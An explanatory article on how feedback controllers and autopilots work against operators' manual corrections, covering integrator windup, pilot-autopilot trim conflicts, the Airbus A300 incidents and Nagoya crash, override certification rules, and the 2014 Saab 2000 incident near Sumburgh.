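# When automatic control systems work against their operators' corrections

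## How a feedback controller responds to a person's hand

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures a quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this for room temperature, cruise control for a car's speed, and an autopilot for altitude or the angle of an aircraft's nose. Feedback controllers are widely used in industry. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), a control engineering textbook, cites a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, 97% of which used a simple method called PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. Much of its appeal is that the controller needs no information about what is pushing the quantity off target. It responds only to the difference, so cruise control increases the throttle whether a headwind or a hill slows the car.

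A feedback controller treats a person's push like any other disturbance. If someone pushes on the controlled system without changing the target or switching the controller off, a well-built controller will cancel the effect of the push. This usually does no harm. But in 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 crashed at Nagoya after its crew and its autopilot had acted against each other and left the aircraft badly out of balance. EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), a European rulemaking proposal, lists this conflict among the contributing causes. The same arrangement exists in server software and in robots, which raises the question of whether AI agents working on a task also treat people's edits as disturbances to cancel.

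### Setpoints and disturbances

Engineers call the target value the setpoint, and the difference between the setpoint and the measured value the error. A person uses the controller's command input, such as the dial on a thermostat or the altitude knob on an autopilot panel, to change the setpoint or operating mode, or to switch the controller off. Anything else that moves the controlled quantity is a disturbance.

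"Disturbance" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. William T. Powers, in *The Control of Perception* (1973), defined it as any variable in a controller's environment that contributes to changes in the controlled quantity and that the same controller does not control. The definition applies whatever the source of the influence and whether or not anyone intended it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a sugary meal, which disturbs the blood glucose level that the body holds steady. A pilot's pull on the control column while the autopilot is holding the nose down is also a disturbance.

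The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers of autopilots and related systems, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), defines an override as a crew action intended to prevent, oppose or alter something the automation is doing without first disengaging it. Disconnecting the automation means switching it off.

### How much of a push survives

The simplest controller pushes back in proportion to the error. Let y be the controlled quantity, r the setpoint, K the strength of the response (its gain) and h the push of a person's hand. Suppose that the two efforts simply add:

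y = K(r − y) + h

Solving for y gives y = (Kr + h)/(1 + K). If K = 9, r = 0 and h = 10, the hand would move y to 10 with the controller off, but with it on, y settles at 1 because the controller pushes back with 9. The person would have to push ten times as hard, with 100, to move y to 10. The system feels like a stiff spring, which gives a little when pushed and stays there as long as the push lasts.

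Engineers dislike that leftover error because it also occurs when no one is touching the system. A heater under proportional control, for example, never quite reaches the set temperature. Åström and Murray give an example in which gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17% after a change of setpoint, matching the 1/(1 + K) above. Raising the gain further would shrink the error, but their process has a lag, which real machinery also has and the equation above leaves out. Because of the lag, the process oscillates more as the gain rises and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

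The usual cure is integral action, control that keeps adding correction for as long as an error lasts. Let u be the effort accumulated so far and k the rate at which it accumulates:

y = u + h

du/dt = k(r − y)

The effort u stops changing only when y equals r, so u settles at r − h. With r = 0 and h = 10, u ends at −10 and y ends at 0. If k is 0.5 per second, y starts at 10, falls to 3.7 after two seconds and is below 0.1 after ten. By then the person is still pushing as hard as at the start, but the controller has cancelled almost all of the effect.

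When the person lets go, the controller's −10 is still there with nothing to balance it, so y swings to −10 and takes about another ten seconds to come back. The person has had a large effect on y, but in the opposite direction to the one they intended.

Åström and Murray give a general proof, independent of the toy equations, that the steady-state error is zero. Suppose that the controller's output and the error have both settled to constant values. If the error were not zero, its integral would keep growing and the output could not be constant. The proof does not assume that the process is linear, but it does assume that a steady state exists. A person can make that assumption false by pushing harder than the machinery can counter or by continually pushing harder.

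### Running out of travel

Every actuator has a limit. A valve can open only so far, and a motor has a top speed. An actuator at its limit is in saturation, which breaks the feedback loop because the actuator stays there however the measurement changes. The authority of an actuator, or of a person's own control, is how much effect it can have at its limit. With an authority of 6, the integral controller above would have stopped at −6, and the person would have kept 4 of their 10.

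When an actuator reaches its limit and the error persists, the controller's integral term keeps growing until the controller commands far more than the actuator can deliver. Engineers call this integrator windup. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a 6° hill after 5 seconds. The throttle opens fully, but the car still loses speed before slowly regaining it. By 25 seconds the car is back at its set speed, but the integral has grown so large that the throttle stays wide open. The car overshoots, and its speed does not settle until about 40 seconds. The standard remedy is to feed the difference between the commanded effort and what the actuator can deliver back into the integrator, which reduces the integral. With this correction, the large overshoot disappears.

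A version of this problem arises in the tail of an aircraft. The horizontal tail pushes the rear of the aircraft up or down, which sets the angle of the nose. The elevator, a hinged flap along the tail's rear edge, moves quickly, so it is suited to handling gusts and landing. But level flight also needs a steady tail force, which changes with speed, loading, flap setting and engine thrust and may last for hours. If the elevator supplied this force, it would stay deflected, adding drag and leaving less travel for quick corrections, and the pilot or autopilot would have to hold a constant force against it. On many aircraft, therefore, the large forward part of the tail, called the stabilizer, also pivots to supply this force. It moves slowly so that the crew has some time to react if its motor runs away. On many types of aircraft, a stabilizer near the end of its range can overcome a fully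 deflected elevator.

Trim is a slow adjustment that takes over the steady load on the controls so that nobody has to hold it. Small aircraft often use a tab on the elevator for this. An aircraft is out of trim when it will pitch or roll sharply as soon as someone releases the force opposing the trim.

Autopilots usually trim automatically. Garmin's *Pitch Axis and Trim* (2026), from the manual for one of the company's autopilots, describes the sequence. A servo motor first moves the pitch control and measures how much torque it is exerting. The trim then runs to reduce that torque. This is in effect integral action, because the trim keeps moving as long as the servo is exerting torque. If the torque comes from a changed load or lowered flaps, the trim relieves it, as intended.

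When a pilot pulls on the controls, the same rule makes the trim work against the pull. The servo resists, and the trim runs nose-down to relieve it. *Battling With The Autopilot*, Plane & Pilot's account of a light-aircraft accident, describes an autopilot whose computer started the trim motor once the servo had sensed a force on the elevator cables for more than three seconds. Garmin's *Overpowering Autopilot Servos* warns pilots that even a small pressure on the pitch controls can make the trim run, and that sustained pressure can drive it to its stop. A pilot who then disengages the autopilot meets larger forces than expected. Garmin advises pilots to put no pressure on the controls while the autopilot is engaged.

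According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilot has usually pulled back and the trim has run nose-down. If the pilot cannot stop the descent, the air loads on the controls rise with the speed and make recovery harder. If the trim has run nose-up, the aircraft can enter a stall that the elevator is not powerful enough to correct.

### Two setpoints for one quantity

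So far the hand has pushed with constant force, but people correcting a machine seldom do that. They watch for the result and push harder when it doesn't come, so the person acts as an integrating controller too.

Suppose the automation's setpoint is +3 and the person's is −3. Each side starts with zero effort and adds effort toward its setpoint at 0.5 per second for every unit of error. The output is the sum of the two efforts, so it starts at 0, which is 3 units from each setpoint. Both efforts therefore grow by 1.5 per second in opposite directions. Their sum stays at 0 and the errors don't change, so the efforts keep growing. Suppose also that the person can exert an effort of at most 12 and the automation can exert more.

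| Time | Automation's effort | Person's effort | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 s | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| 8 s | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| 10 s | +13.9 | −12 | +1.9 |
| 12 s | +14.6 | −12 | +2.6 |
| Much later | +15 | −12 | +3 |

For eight seconds, an instrument that showed only the output would have given no sign of the conflict. Then the person reaches their limit, and the output drifts to the automation's setpoint while they push as hard as they can. The outcome depends on how much authority each side has. If the automation's limit had been 14, it would have taken the output only to +2, and if its limit had been 10, the person would have overpowered it.

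If someone switches the automation off at the eighth second, the result depends on where its +12 is stored. An autopilot servo's torque vanishes at disconnection, so a person still pushing with −12 would send the output to −12. A stabilizer stays where the trim motor left it, so the output remains at 0 while the person keeps holding −12. If they let go, it jumps to +12, which is four times the +3 the automation was set to hold and on the opposite side of zero from the person's target. Letting go with the automation still running would cause the same jump, but the automation would then bring the output back close to +3 within about ten seconds. Disconnecting stops the automation from opposing the person, but someone then has to undo the stabilizer's +12 by hand.

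The remedy for windup does not help here, at least in the form Åström and Murray describe. It reduces the integral only when the controller commands more than the actuator can deliver. If a person opposes an actuator that is moving freely within its range, the remedy does not act, and the integral builds up to +12 as designed.

Pilots have experienced this last outcome in flight. The US National Academies studied aircraft-pilot coupling, in which a pilot's inputs and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other until the aircraft leaves its intended flight path. They found that accidents and incidents of this kind happened when pilots suddenly had to take manual control, often because the autopilot had disengaged while the aircraft was grossly out of trim and the pilot did not know it.

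Powers had described the general case in 1973. He was a control engineer who had worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War and then used them to model human behaviour, and he was interested in people with incompatible goals. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes the central passage. Powers defines conflict as two control systems acting on the same quantity with different reference levels, his term for setpoints. The two systems can never both have zero error, so their outputs must push in opposite directions. His example is two people who arrive at the same moment on opposite sides of a swinging door. They do not simply come to rest against each other, as two rocks would. New Savanna adds that each person feels the door moving the wrong way and pushes harder.

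Powers concluded, counterintuitively, that "the higher the quality of the control system, the more violent and disabling" the conflict. The algebra supports this. If the two integrating controllers above are replaced with proportional ones, as Powers models them in his appendix, the output is again 0, each side has an error of 3, and each effort settles at 3K, where K is the gain. Two controllers with a gain of 1 therefore push against each other with a force of 3, while two with a gain of 9, each of which would cut an ordinary disturbance to a tenth, push with a force of 27. Integral action removes ordinary disturbances entirely, but in a conflict it makes the efforts keep growing until something saturates or breaks.

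A person and a controller conflict in this way only when they control the same quantity. Powers pointed out that many controllers can work independently in one environment, for example when one controls the sum of two quantities and another controls their difference. Each disturbs the other, but each can cancel the disturbance because both errors can be zero at the same time. This is roughly the case when a pilot banks an aircraft while the autopilot holds its altitude. If the pilot pulls the nose up while the autopilot holds a descent, they conflict because both are trying to control the aircraft's vertical path.

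The two-controller model oversimplifies the person at the controls by giving them a fixed reference and a single way of pursuing it. Real operators notice that something is wrong and try another control, ask a colleague, or let go. The model describes what happens until they do, and a few seconds is long enough for an integrating controller to build up a large output opposing the operator.

In the engineering literature, a force fight is the load that two actuators on the same control surface exert on each other when they drive it toward different positions. Manufacturers often fit two in case one fails. The term could also be used more loosely for a pilot and an autopilot pushing one elevator in opposite directions. In *Force Fight Compensation for Redundant Electro-Mechanical Flight Control Actuators*, Kowalski, Windelberg and colleagues (2018) studied a pair of electric actuators driving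 one aileron, the surface on the wing that rolls the aircraft. The opposing force is roughly the difference between the actuators' positions multiplied by the stiffness of their attachments. Since the attachments are very stiff, a small error in one position sensor or a little play in a joint is enough to produce a large load.

Both actuators in that case receive the same instruction, and they conflict because the measurements are imperfect. To resolve the conflict, Kowalski and colleagues measured the force at each actuator and fed the difference to a further controller with integral action, which adjusted the two position setpoints until the difference was zero. It adjusted the setpoints because more effort from either actuator would only have raised the load.

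### The same hand as an instruction

In the integral controller, y = u + h and du/dt = k(r − y). A person who wants y to be 10 can add 10 to h or set r to 10. Adding 10 to h moves y to 10 for a moment, but the controller then brings it back to 0. Setting r to 10 moves y to 10 and keeps it there with no effort from the person, and the controller then counteracts every disturbance, including the next push by hand. The person's intention is the same in both cases, but only r conveys it to the controller, which measures y and can't determine from that sum how much the person contributed.

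Designers can choose which terminal a control connects to, and on aircraft they have made different choices for the control wheel. In what the FAA calls control wheel steering, the pilot flies through the autopilot. The pilot's pull on the wheel is the command, and the autopilot's machinery moves the surfaces to match. No automatic guidance competes with the pilot, though the trim may still run by itself. In what the FAA calls a supervisory override, the pilot overpowers the servo while the autopilot remains engaged. When the pilot releases the wheel, the autopilot resumes control in its previous modes. If it was holding a selected altitude, it presumably returns to that altitude.

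Touch control steering lies between the two. The pilot holds down a button that physically uncouples the servos and flies the aircraft by hand. When the pilot releases the button, the autopilot takes over again from the aircraft's new attitude, with its old modes still selected. While the servos are uncoupled, they can't oppose the pilot's hand.

Industrial controllers have a comparable switch. In the design Åström and Murray describe, switching from automatic to manual connects the operator's buttons directly to the actuator. The controller keeps running, but a feedback path makes its output follow the operator's input. This prevents windup and keeps the actuator from jumping when the operator switches back to automatic. But if the operator has not changed the setpoint, the controller will start from the operator's position and then move the actuator away from it.

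Operators need to know which arrangement they have, but they can't rely on its name, because the FAA notes that manufacturers use "control wheel steering" for several different systems. The light aircraft in Plane & Pilot's account had a "control wheel steering" button on its yoke. Pressing it released the servos, which fits the FAA's definition of touch control steering. If the pilot pulled steadily on the yoke with the autopilot engaged and the button not pressed, the trim would start running in the opposite direction after three seconds.

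## Earlier Airbus incidents and the certification rule on autopilot override

China Airlines Flight 140, which crashed at Nagoya in April 1994, was an Airbus A300-600. On that aircraft, pushing the control column with more than 15 kilograms of force (33 pounds) disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode, which flies the aircraft up and away from an abandoned landing. During the approach, the first officer triggered that mode by accident. He pushed the column for about half a minute to regain the approach path, while the autopilot moved the stabilizer to its nose-up limit. When the thrust then increased, the nose rose steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

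Airbus had known of this kind of conflict for nine years. An appendix to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account of the crash, describes three earlier flights on which crews pushed against the autopilot of an A300 or A310 and survived.

### Crews who pushed against the autopilot

On 1 March 1985, an A300-600 was descending on approach with its autopilot engaged. At the selected altitude of 4,200 feet, the autopilot began to level off. The crew evidently believed it was off and pushed on the column to keep descending. As the aircraft sank below 4,200 feet, the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer nose-up to regain the altitude, and continued until the stabilizer reached its stop, with the elevators at their nose-down stop. The stabilizer has more authority than the elevators, so the nose rose to about 10° above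 the horizon.

The crew then reduced thrust, probably to bring the nose down, and the speed fell to 119 knots. When they restored power, the nose rose further, to 24°. According to the FAA's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, a review of the Nagoya crash and its lessons, a rapid increase in thrust pitches the nose up on any aircraft whose engines hang below the wing. The A300 crew escaped partly because the autopilot changed mode and began to trim nose-down. A few seconds later the captain took over and trimmed by hand, which disconnected the autopilot.

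At Helsinki on 9 January 1989, the captain of an A300B4 accidentally triggered go-around mode at 860 feet, much as the first officer did at Nagoya. He pushed on the column to spare the passengers an unpleasant pull-up. The stabilizer had moved to 8° nose-up by the time the autopilot disconnected. Either the captain had switched it off or it had disconnected for a reason the Finnish investigators did not know. Both pilots thought it was still engaged. The captain then decided to go around after all. With the added thrust, the nose rose to 35.5° and the speed fell to 94 knots, although he was holding the column fully forward. The pilots recovered by trimming nose-down with the manual trim wheel.

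The most extreme case involved an A310 of Interflug, the former East German state airline, at Moscow on 11 February 1991. Air traffic control told the crew to abandon their approach. They set a target altitude of 2,260 feet and engaged go-around mode at 1,275 feet. The aircraft was light and climbed fast, so the pilot pushed on the column to lower the nose. The autopilot trimmed the stabilizer in the opposite direction, until the elevators were at 14° nose-down and the stabilizer at 12° nose-up.

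At 1,503 feet, the autopilot changed automatically to the mode that captures a selected altitude. The crew were still pushing, and in this mode their push disconnected the autopilot. The servo no longer opposed them, but the stabilizer stayed where it was and the engines were still at high thrust. The nose rose to 88°, almost vertical, and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled at 4,327 feet, dropped to 1,487 feet and then climbed steeply again. It repeated this cycle, rising higher each time, and reached 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. The crew regained control at 8,715 feet. They had reduced thrust during the fourth descent, and had also unintentionally operated the electric trim switch, which moved the stabilizer nose-down.

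In the earlier arithmetic, switching off the automation left the trim's +12 in place for someone to undo by hand. The Moscow crew didn't know they had any trim to undo and, like the Helsinki crew, believed the autopilot was still engaged. On the A300-600, the electric trim switch does nothing while the autopilot is on, so a pilot who believes it is on has little reason to try the switch. The Moscow incident also showed that disconnection by force has to happen early, before the stabilizer has moved far.

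### A modification that arrived in stages

On the A300-600 as originally designed, a pilot who pushed hard enough could overpower the autopilot's servo and move the elevators, but this did not disconnect the autopilot, which kept trimming. Airbus described this override in its flight manual as protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally. According to the FAA, one of the design assumptions behind the accident was that crews would not make prolonged control inputs with the automatic system engaged.

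In June 1985, three months after the first incident, Airbus warned operators about overriding the autopilot. The first change to the equipment came in March 1988, and the second in June 1993, after the Helsinki and Moscow incidents. The table shows what a push or pull of more than 15 kilograms did at each stage, with heights given above the ground.

| | Go-around mode, above 400 ft | Landing mode, above 400 ft | Either mode, below 400 ft | Other modes |
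|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first designed | Stays engaged | Stays engaged | Stays engaged | Stays engaged |
| With the 1988 change | Stays engaged | Disconnects | Stays engaged | Disconnects |
| With the 1993 change | Disconnects | Disconnects | Stays engaged | Disconnects |

The Nagoya aircraft was built with the 1988 change but did not have the 1993 one. During the approach, its crew were pushing on the control column in go-around mode above 400 feet, where only the 1993 change would have disconnected the autopilot.

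Airbus announced the 1993 change in service bulletin A300-22-6021, dated 24 June. A service bulletin notifies operators of an inspection or modification. Airbus graded this one "Recommended", which ranked below "Mandatory" but above "Desirable" and "Optional". The stated advantages were operational benefits and passenger comfort. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered that Airbus had not clearly explained the reasons for the bulletin and that operators had hardly understood what had happened in the three incidents.

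China Airlines received the bulletin on 29 July 1993. The work involved modifying the two flight control computers on each aircraft. The airline could not do this itself and had to send the computers to the manufacturer's repair centre in Singapore. It judged the change not urgent and decided to have each computer modified the next time it needed repair. The delay may have seemed modest, since the airline had sent four computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992. But it sent none between the date of the bulletin and the crash ten months later, so none were modified. The Singapore centre did not start the modification work until December 1993.

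The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and kept the aircraft from becoming so badly out of trim. The forces in the flight manual support this. A pilot needed about 20 kilograms of force to push the elevators nose-down against the autopilot, and with the modification, 15 would have disconnected it. Unlike at Moscow, the autopilots would presumably have disconnected near the start of the push, before the stabilizer had moved far.

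A crew that knew the manual well might still have avoided the conflict, because in January 1991 Airbus had added a caution that overriding the autopilot did not cancel its trim orders and could be hazardous in landing and go-around modes. But the same manual presented the override as a way to regain control from a faulty autopilot, without explaining how pilots could recognise when to use it. It also described a "supervisory override", which let pilots help the autopilot capture the approach path by pressing on the controls. The commission thought that experience with this function might have led the Nagoya crew to believe they could override the autopilot throughout the approach.

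### What the authorities ordered

The commission criticised the DGAC, the French civil aviation authority responsible for Airbus designs, for not making the modification compulsory before the crash by issuing an airworthiness directive. Taiwan's authority was the first to act after the crash. On 3 May 1994, a week later, it ordered China Airlines to modify its computers promptly, and the airline finished the work by 7 September.

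The French accident investigation bureau recommended on 8 June that a pilot's override disconnect the autopilot in landing and go-around modes, and that the resulting modifications be mandatory. The DGAC issued its directive on 17 August and gave operators 24 months to modify the computers. Japan followed with the same deadline. Airbus changed the bulletin's status from "Recommended" to "Mandatory" on 13 December.

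In 1994, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, sent the FAA three recommendations. The first, A-94-164, was to require immediate and recurrent training on the danger of opposing the autopilot by hand in landing or go-around mode. The second, A-94-165, was to require modifications so that the autopilot would disconnect in response to a specified input on the flight controls or trim, at any altitude and in any mode. The third, A-94-166, was to require a noticeable alert to the crew whenever the stabilizer was moving, whatever had commanded the movement.

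The FAA's directive, AD 94-21-07, took effect on 2 November 1994 and covered all A310s and A300-600s. Operators had 10 days to revise the flight manual and 60 days to modify the computers, far less time than the French and Japanese authorities had allowed. The FAA later replaced the directive with AD 98-17-09.

The modification that AD 94-21-07 required did not go as far as the NTSB had asked. The autopilot still did not disconnect below 400 feet in landing or go-around mode (see the last row of the table). The commission pointed out that a crew starting a go-around from low altitude could still push against a steep climb, drive the stabilizer nose-up and end up out of trim. It recommended that Airbus review the disconnect and override functions so that crews could safely take control by force at any altitude, and consider ways to stop a prolonged override from moving the stabilizer against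 the elevators.

### The present rule

The general rule on autopilots took longer to change. The FAA (1997) asked an advisory committee for recommendations on harmonising its autopilot standard with the European one. It published a proposal in August 2004 and the final rule in April 2006. The trade press report *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (AIN, 2006) described the result as closer to what the NTSB had championed and European authorities already used.

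The certification rule for transport aircraft is section 25.1329 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (l), as printed in the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, provides that the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard when the flightcrew applies an override ...". Paragraph (m) sets the same requirement for automatic thrust control when a pilot moves the thrust levers against it. Under paragraph (d), the jolt from switching off any automatic control function in normal conditions may cause only a minor departure from the flight path, which the crew can handle well within their capabilities.

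The European counterpart is CS 25.1329 in EASA's certification specifications. EASA's 2006 proposal, which included its finding on Nagoya, was part of the work on that text.

Paragraph (l) prescribes a result and leaves the design to the manufacturer. It sets no force threshold and doesn't require the autopilot to disconnect. Under the FAA's guidance on what it will accept, the autopilot should disengage when one or both pilots apply a force consistent with an intention to overpower it. A smaller force held for a long time should not create a hazard. In an example close to what happened at Moscow, the FAA says the automatic trim should not run against the pilot if this would make the aircraft move unacceptably once the autopilot disconnected.

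A manufacturer may still build an autopilot that never disconnects in response to force. Under the guidance, a sustained override of such an autopilot should not create a hazard, even if the pilot abruptly lets go of the controls. The manufacturer may rely partly on an alert and a crew procedure to prevent the hazard, which is weaker protection than the NTSB had wanted for the Airbus types.

The standards apply to newly certified designs, so aircraft approved earlier could keep their existing autopilots. The autopilot on the Saab 2000 that went out of control near Sumburgh in 2014 did not disconnect when the pilot overrode it.

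### Disconnect, stop trimming, warn or follow

Designers have four main ways to keep a pilot's push from leaving the aircraft out of trim. The controller in the earlier equation, y = u + h, measured only y. An autopilot that also measures the force on the column can detect h, the pilot's push, directly and respond to it differently than to a gust.

If the autopilot disconnects when the pilot applies force to the controls, it stops working against the pilot's corrections. This is simple for pilots to understand because the aircraft then responds as in ordinary manual flight. But any trim changes already made remain, and the autopilot can disconnect when nobody intended it to. Paragraph (j) of the US rule therefore requires both a visual and an audible warning after every disconnection.

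The autopilot can also stay engaged but stop trimming while the pilot pushes. In the equation, this freezes the part of the accumulated effort u that outlasts the push. The pilot still has to push against the servo, but the stabilizer does not build up a large opposing effort. If the pilot lets go, the autopilot resumes from roughly the same trim as before. The drawback is that the aircraft may need retrimming during the push for other reasons, for example because the crew have lowered the flaps or changed the thrust. If the autopilot then disconnects, the pilot has to correct the resulting imbalance, which would normally be much smaller than if the stabilizer had moved to full travel against the push.

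A warning still allows the pilot and autopilot to work against each other, and relies on the crew to resolve the conflict. While developing the A300-600, Airbus designed an audible signal, called the "whooler", that sounded when the stabilizer moved in either manual or automatic flight. The British aviation authority complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked for a reduction, so Airbus silenced it whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission thought that a continuous sound at Nagoya would have led the crew to recognise that something was wrong and check the automatic system. The crew's only indications of stabilizer movement were small position indicators and turning trim wheels beside the centre pedestal. The cockpit was dark, and the pilots were looking ahead.

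An incident five months after Nagoya gives some reason to doubt that the sound would have been enough. On 24 September 1994, an A310 from Bucharest was approaching Paris Orly with its autopilot off and its automatic thrust on. The thrust levers advanced after an automatic mode change that the crew had not noticed. A pilot then trimmed the stabilizer almost 13° nose-up while the elevators were moving nose-down. The whooler sounded for ten seconds, but the nose still rose to 59°. The aircraft climbed to 4,000 feet and stalled before the crew recovered at 830 feet. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot operating the trim switch expects to hear the trim moving. At Nagoya the sound would have been unexpected, and more likely to attract attention.

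The FAA's current guidance calls for alerts before an autopilot disconnection that would leave the pilot with a badly out-of-trim aircraft, under the heading "bark before bite". The alert should give the crew time to take hold of the controls and disconnect the autopilot themselves. The FAA also warns manufacturers to set the threshold so that the alert does not become a nuisance, as the whooler had during automatic landings.

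The remaining option is for the autopilot to follow the pilot, as in the control wheel steering described earlier. The A300-600 had this mode, in which force on the wheel or column changed the pitch and bank that the autopilot held. This suits a pilot who means to change the flight path, but it is less suitable if the pilot has leaned on the column by accident.

### Choosing the threshold

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed TriStar, left the autopilot holding 2,000 feet over the Florida Everglades while they worked on a problem with a landing gear light. Investigators thought that slight pressure on the control column had released the altitude hold while leaving the autopilot engaged. The aircraft descended so gently that nobody noticed in time, and the crash killed about a hundred people.

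At Nagoya the autopilot resisted a pilot's deliberate push on the column as if it were a disturbance, whereas the TriStar's autopilot probably treated an accidental push as a command. Lowering the force at which an autopilot treats a push as a command makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. No threshold can rule out both, because pilots sometimes lean heavily on the column by accident and sometimes push it gently on purpose.

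Airbus addressed both errors in its 1993 bulletin. It listed among the advantages that the autopilot would disconnect in go-around mode and would no longer disengage when a pilot merely took firm hold of the column. The FAA similarly says the autopilot should not disconnect when a pilot gently bumps the column while getting into or out of the seat during cruise. It notes that 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) has proved to be a significant override force on some aircraft outside the approach. Airbus chose 15 kilograms, about a third more.

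A force threshold easily detects the hard, brief push or pull of a pilot avoiding another aircraft. But a pilot trying to "assist" the autopilot may apply a smaller force for much longer without reaching the threshold. If the trim responds to the load on the servo, as in the Garmin system described earlier, it can move a long way in that time. A lower threshold would detect more of these pushes but cause more accidental disconnections. Stopping the trim during an override avoids most of this problem. The designer can then set the threshold high enough to ignore bumps, because a push below it no longer makes the stabilizer move in the opposite direction.

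An accidental release is also less dangerous if the crew know about it immediately. The disconnection warning would not necessarily cover a case like Eastern 401, in which the autopilot stayed engaged and only its mode changed. In its guidance, the FAA recommends clear indications for mode changes that affect how the aircraft flies, but cautions that an indication on the display may not get a busy crew's attention. If missing a mode change could be unsafe, the manufacturer may have to add an alert.

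The disconnect threshold is hardest to choose close to the ground. If the autopilot disconnects accidentally during an automatic landing, the pilot has little time to take over, so the FAA accepts higher thresholds on some aircraft for certain approaches, landings and go-arounds. But a pilot who deliberately pushes against the autopilot at that height has just as little time to notice that it is opposing them. All the Airbus crews who fought their autopilots were on approach or beginning a go-around.

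## A Saab 2000 near Sumburgh, 2014

The Saab 2000 is a twin-turboprop airliner with about 50 seats. Regulators certified it in 1994, twelve years before the present US rule on autopilot override. Its autopilot stayed engaged when a pilot pushed or pulled the control column against it, and could trim the aircraft in the opposite direction. On the evening of 15 December 2014, a Loganair crew carrying 30 passengers pulled against the autopilot for more than two minutes off Shetland. The aircraft climbed, then dived to within about 1,100 feet of the sea.

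*Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), reconstructs the flight from recorded data. The pilots remembered it differently in several respects. No sound recording exists to settle the differences, because the cockpit voice recorder held only 30 minutes and had recorded over the event by the time the aircraft parked.

### From the lightning strike to the dive

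The crew were approaching Sumburgh at 2,000 feet, with the autopilot engaged, when their weather radar showed a storm just west of the airport. The commander gave up the approach and selected a southerly heading. The autopilot made the turn and continued to hold 2,000 feet. At 19:10:20, while he was telling air traffic control his plan, lightning struck the nose and left through the tail. The damage was minor, and engineers later found no fault in the elevators or the autopilot.

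The commander took the controls and began to pull back on the column, adding a little power. He believed that the lightning had disconnected the autopilot and that the aircraft was descending, but the autopilot was still engaged and set to 2,000 feet. As his pull raised the aircraft above that altitude, the autopilot trimmed nose-down to return to it. He recalled also pressing the nose-up trim switches on his control wheel, but they had no effect on this aircraft while the autopilot was on. The co-pilot helped him with both the column and the trim switches.

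Over the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled harder and the trim moved further against them. The aircraft climbed in steps, descending briefly twice when they relaxed their pull. At 4,000 feet they were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force (36 kilograms), and the column was almost fully back. The aircraft stayed near that height for about ten seconds while its nose began to drop, then dived.

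| Height above the sea | Rate of descent | State of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ft | Roughly level | Column almost fully back, trim approaching 9° nose-down |
| 3,600 ft | 4,250 ft/min | Nose 10° below the horizon; autopilot disconnects |
| 2,800 ft | 6,800 ft/min | Column fully back, speed 292 knots |
| 1,600 ft | 9,500 ft/min | Fastest descent |
| About 1,100 ft | None | Lowest point; the climb begins |

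The nose reached 19° below the horizon and the speed reached 330 knots. That was 80 knots above the maximum operating speed at that height, and faster than the 318 knots that test pilots had reached during certification.

The autopilot disconnected because one of its two computers received no valid data for at least 99 milliseconds from an air data computer, which measures airspeed and altitude. The AAIB found no other technical fault during the incident. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, but the trim switches now worked, and the pilots used them while holding the column fully back. The commander also applied full power, though Saab's simulation showed that the aircraft would have recovered at a similar height with the engines at idle.

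Flight Safety Australia's *Thunderstruck*, a magazine account of the incident, concludes that without this fault the aircraft would very probably have hit the sea. But it places the disconnection at 1,100 feet, whereas the recorder shows 3,600. Even without the fault, the autopilot would have disconnected when the nose reached 17° below the horizon. That would have happened later in the dive, however, and at 6,800 feet per minute an aircraft loses more than 110 feet every second, so a delay of a few seconds could have used up much of the remaining height.

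### Why a full pull did not raise the nose

The Saab 2000's stabilizer is fixed, unlike the A300's, and its trim moves the elevators without moving the control column. Computers determine the elevator movement by adding together the pilot's input through the column, the trim input and some small automatic corrections for stability.

The column's contribution to elevator movement depends on airspeed. At low speed, each degree of column movement commands 2° of elevator. At 274 knots and above, it commands only 0.53°, presumably because a fast aircraft needs less elevator for the same manoeuvre. The trim moves more slowly at high speed, but its range does not shrink. With the column at its rear limit of 12° and the trim fully nose-down, the two contributions compare as follows.

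| Airspeed | Column fully back | Trim fully nose-down | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24° nose-up | 10° nose-down | 14° nose-up |
| About 270 knots | 6.4° nose-up | 10° nose-down | 3.6° nose-down |

During the climb, the column still had more effect than the trim. The trim was near neutral when the pilots began to pull, and it moved slowly, so they could offset it by pulling further. When they eased off, the trim was enough to lower the nose, which explains the two brief descents.

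By 4,000 feet the column had almost no travel left. The trim had reached nearly 9° nose-down, and pulling the column 12° back can cancel 9° of trim only if each degree of column commands at least 0.75° of elevator. The aircraft had sped up, which reduced that ratio. Once the trim exceeded what the column could cancel, the nose dropped and the speed rose further, so a full pull commanded even less elevator. The autopilot had no function to limit this, and had continued to trim nose-down after the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed.

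The commander's limit fell as the aircraft accelerated, unlike the person's limit in the earlier two-controller model, which was fixed. He could not tell this from the column, which was fully back whether the elevators were deflected up or down.

### Opposition that felt like damage

Both pilots told investigators that the autopilot had disconnected as soon as the lightning struck, and that they had heard the "cavalry charge", the autopilot's disconnection warning. Neither remembered climbing above 2,000 feet. They may have been remembering the tone from the actual disconnection, almost three minutes later.

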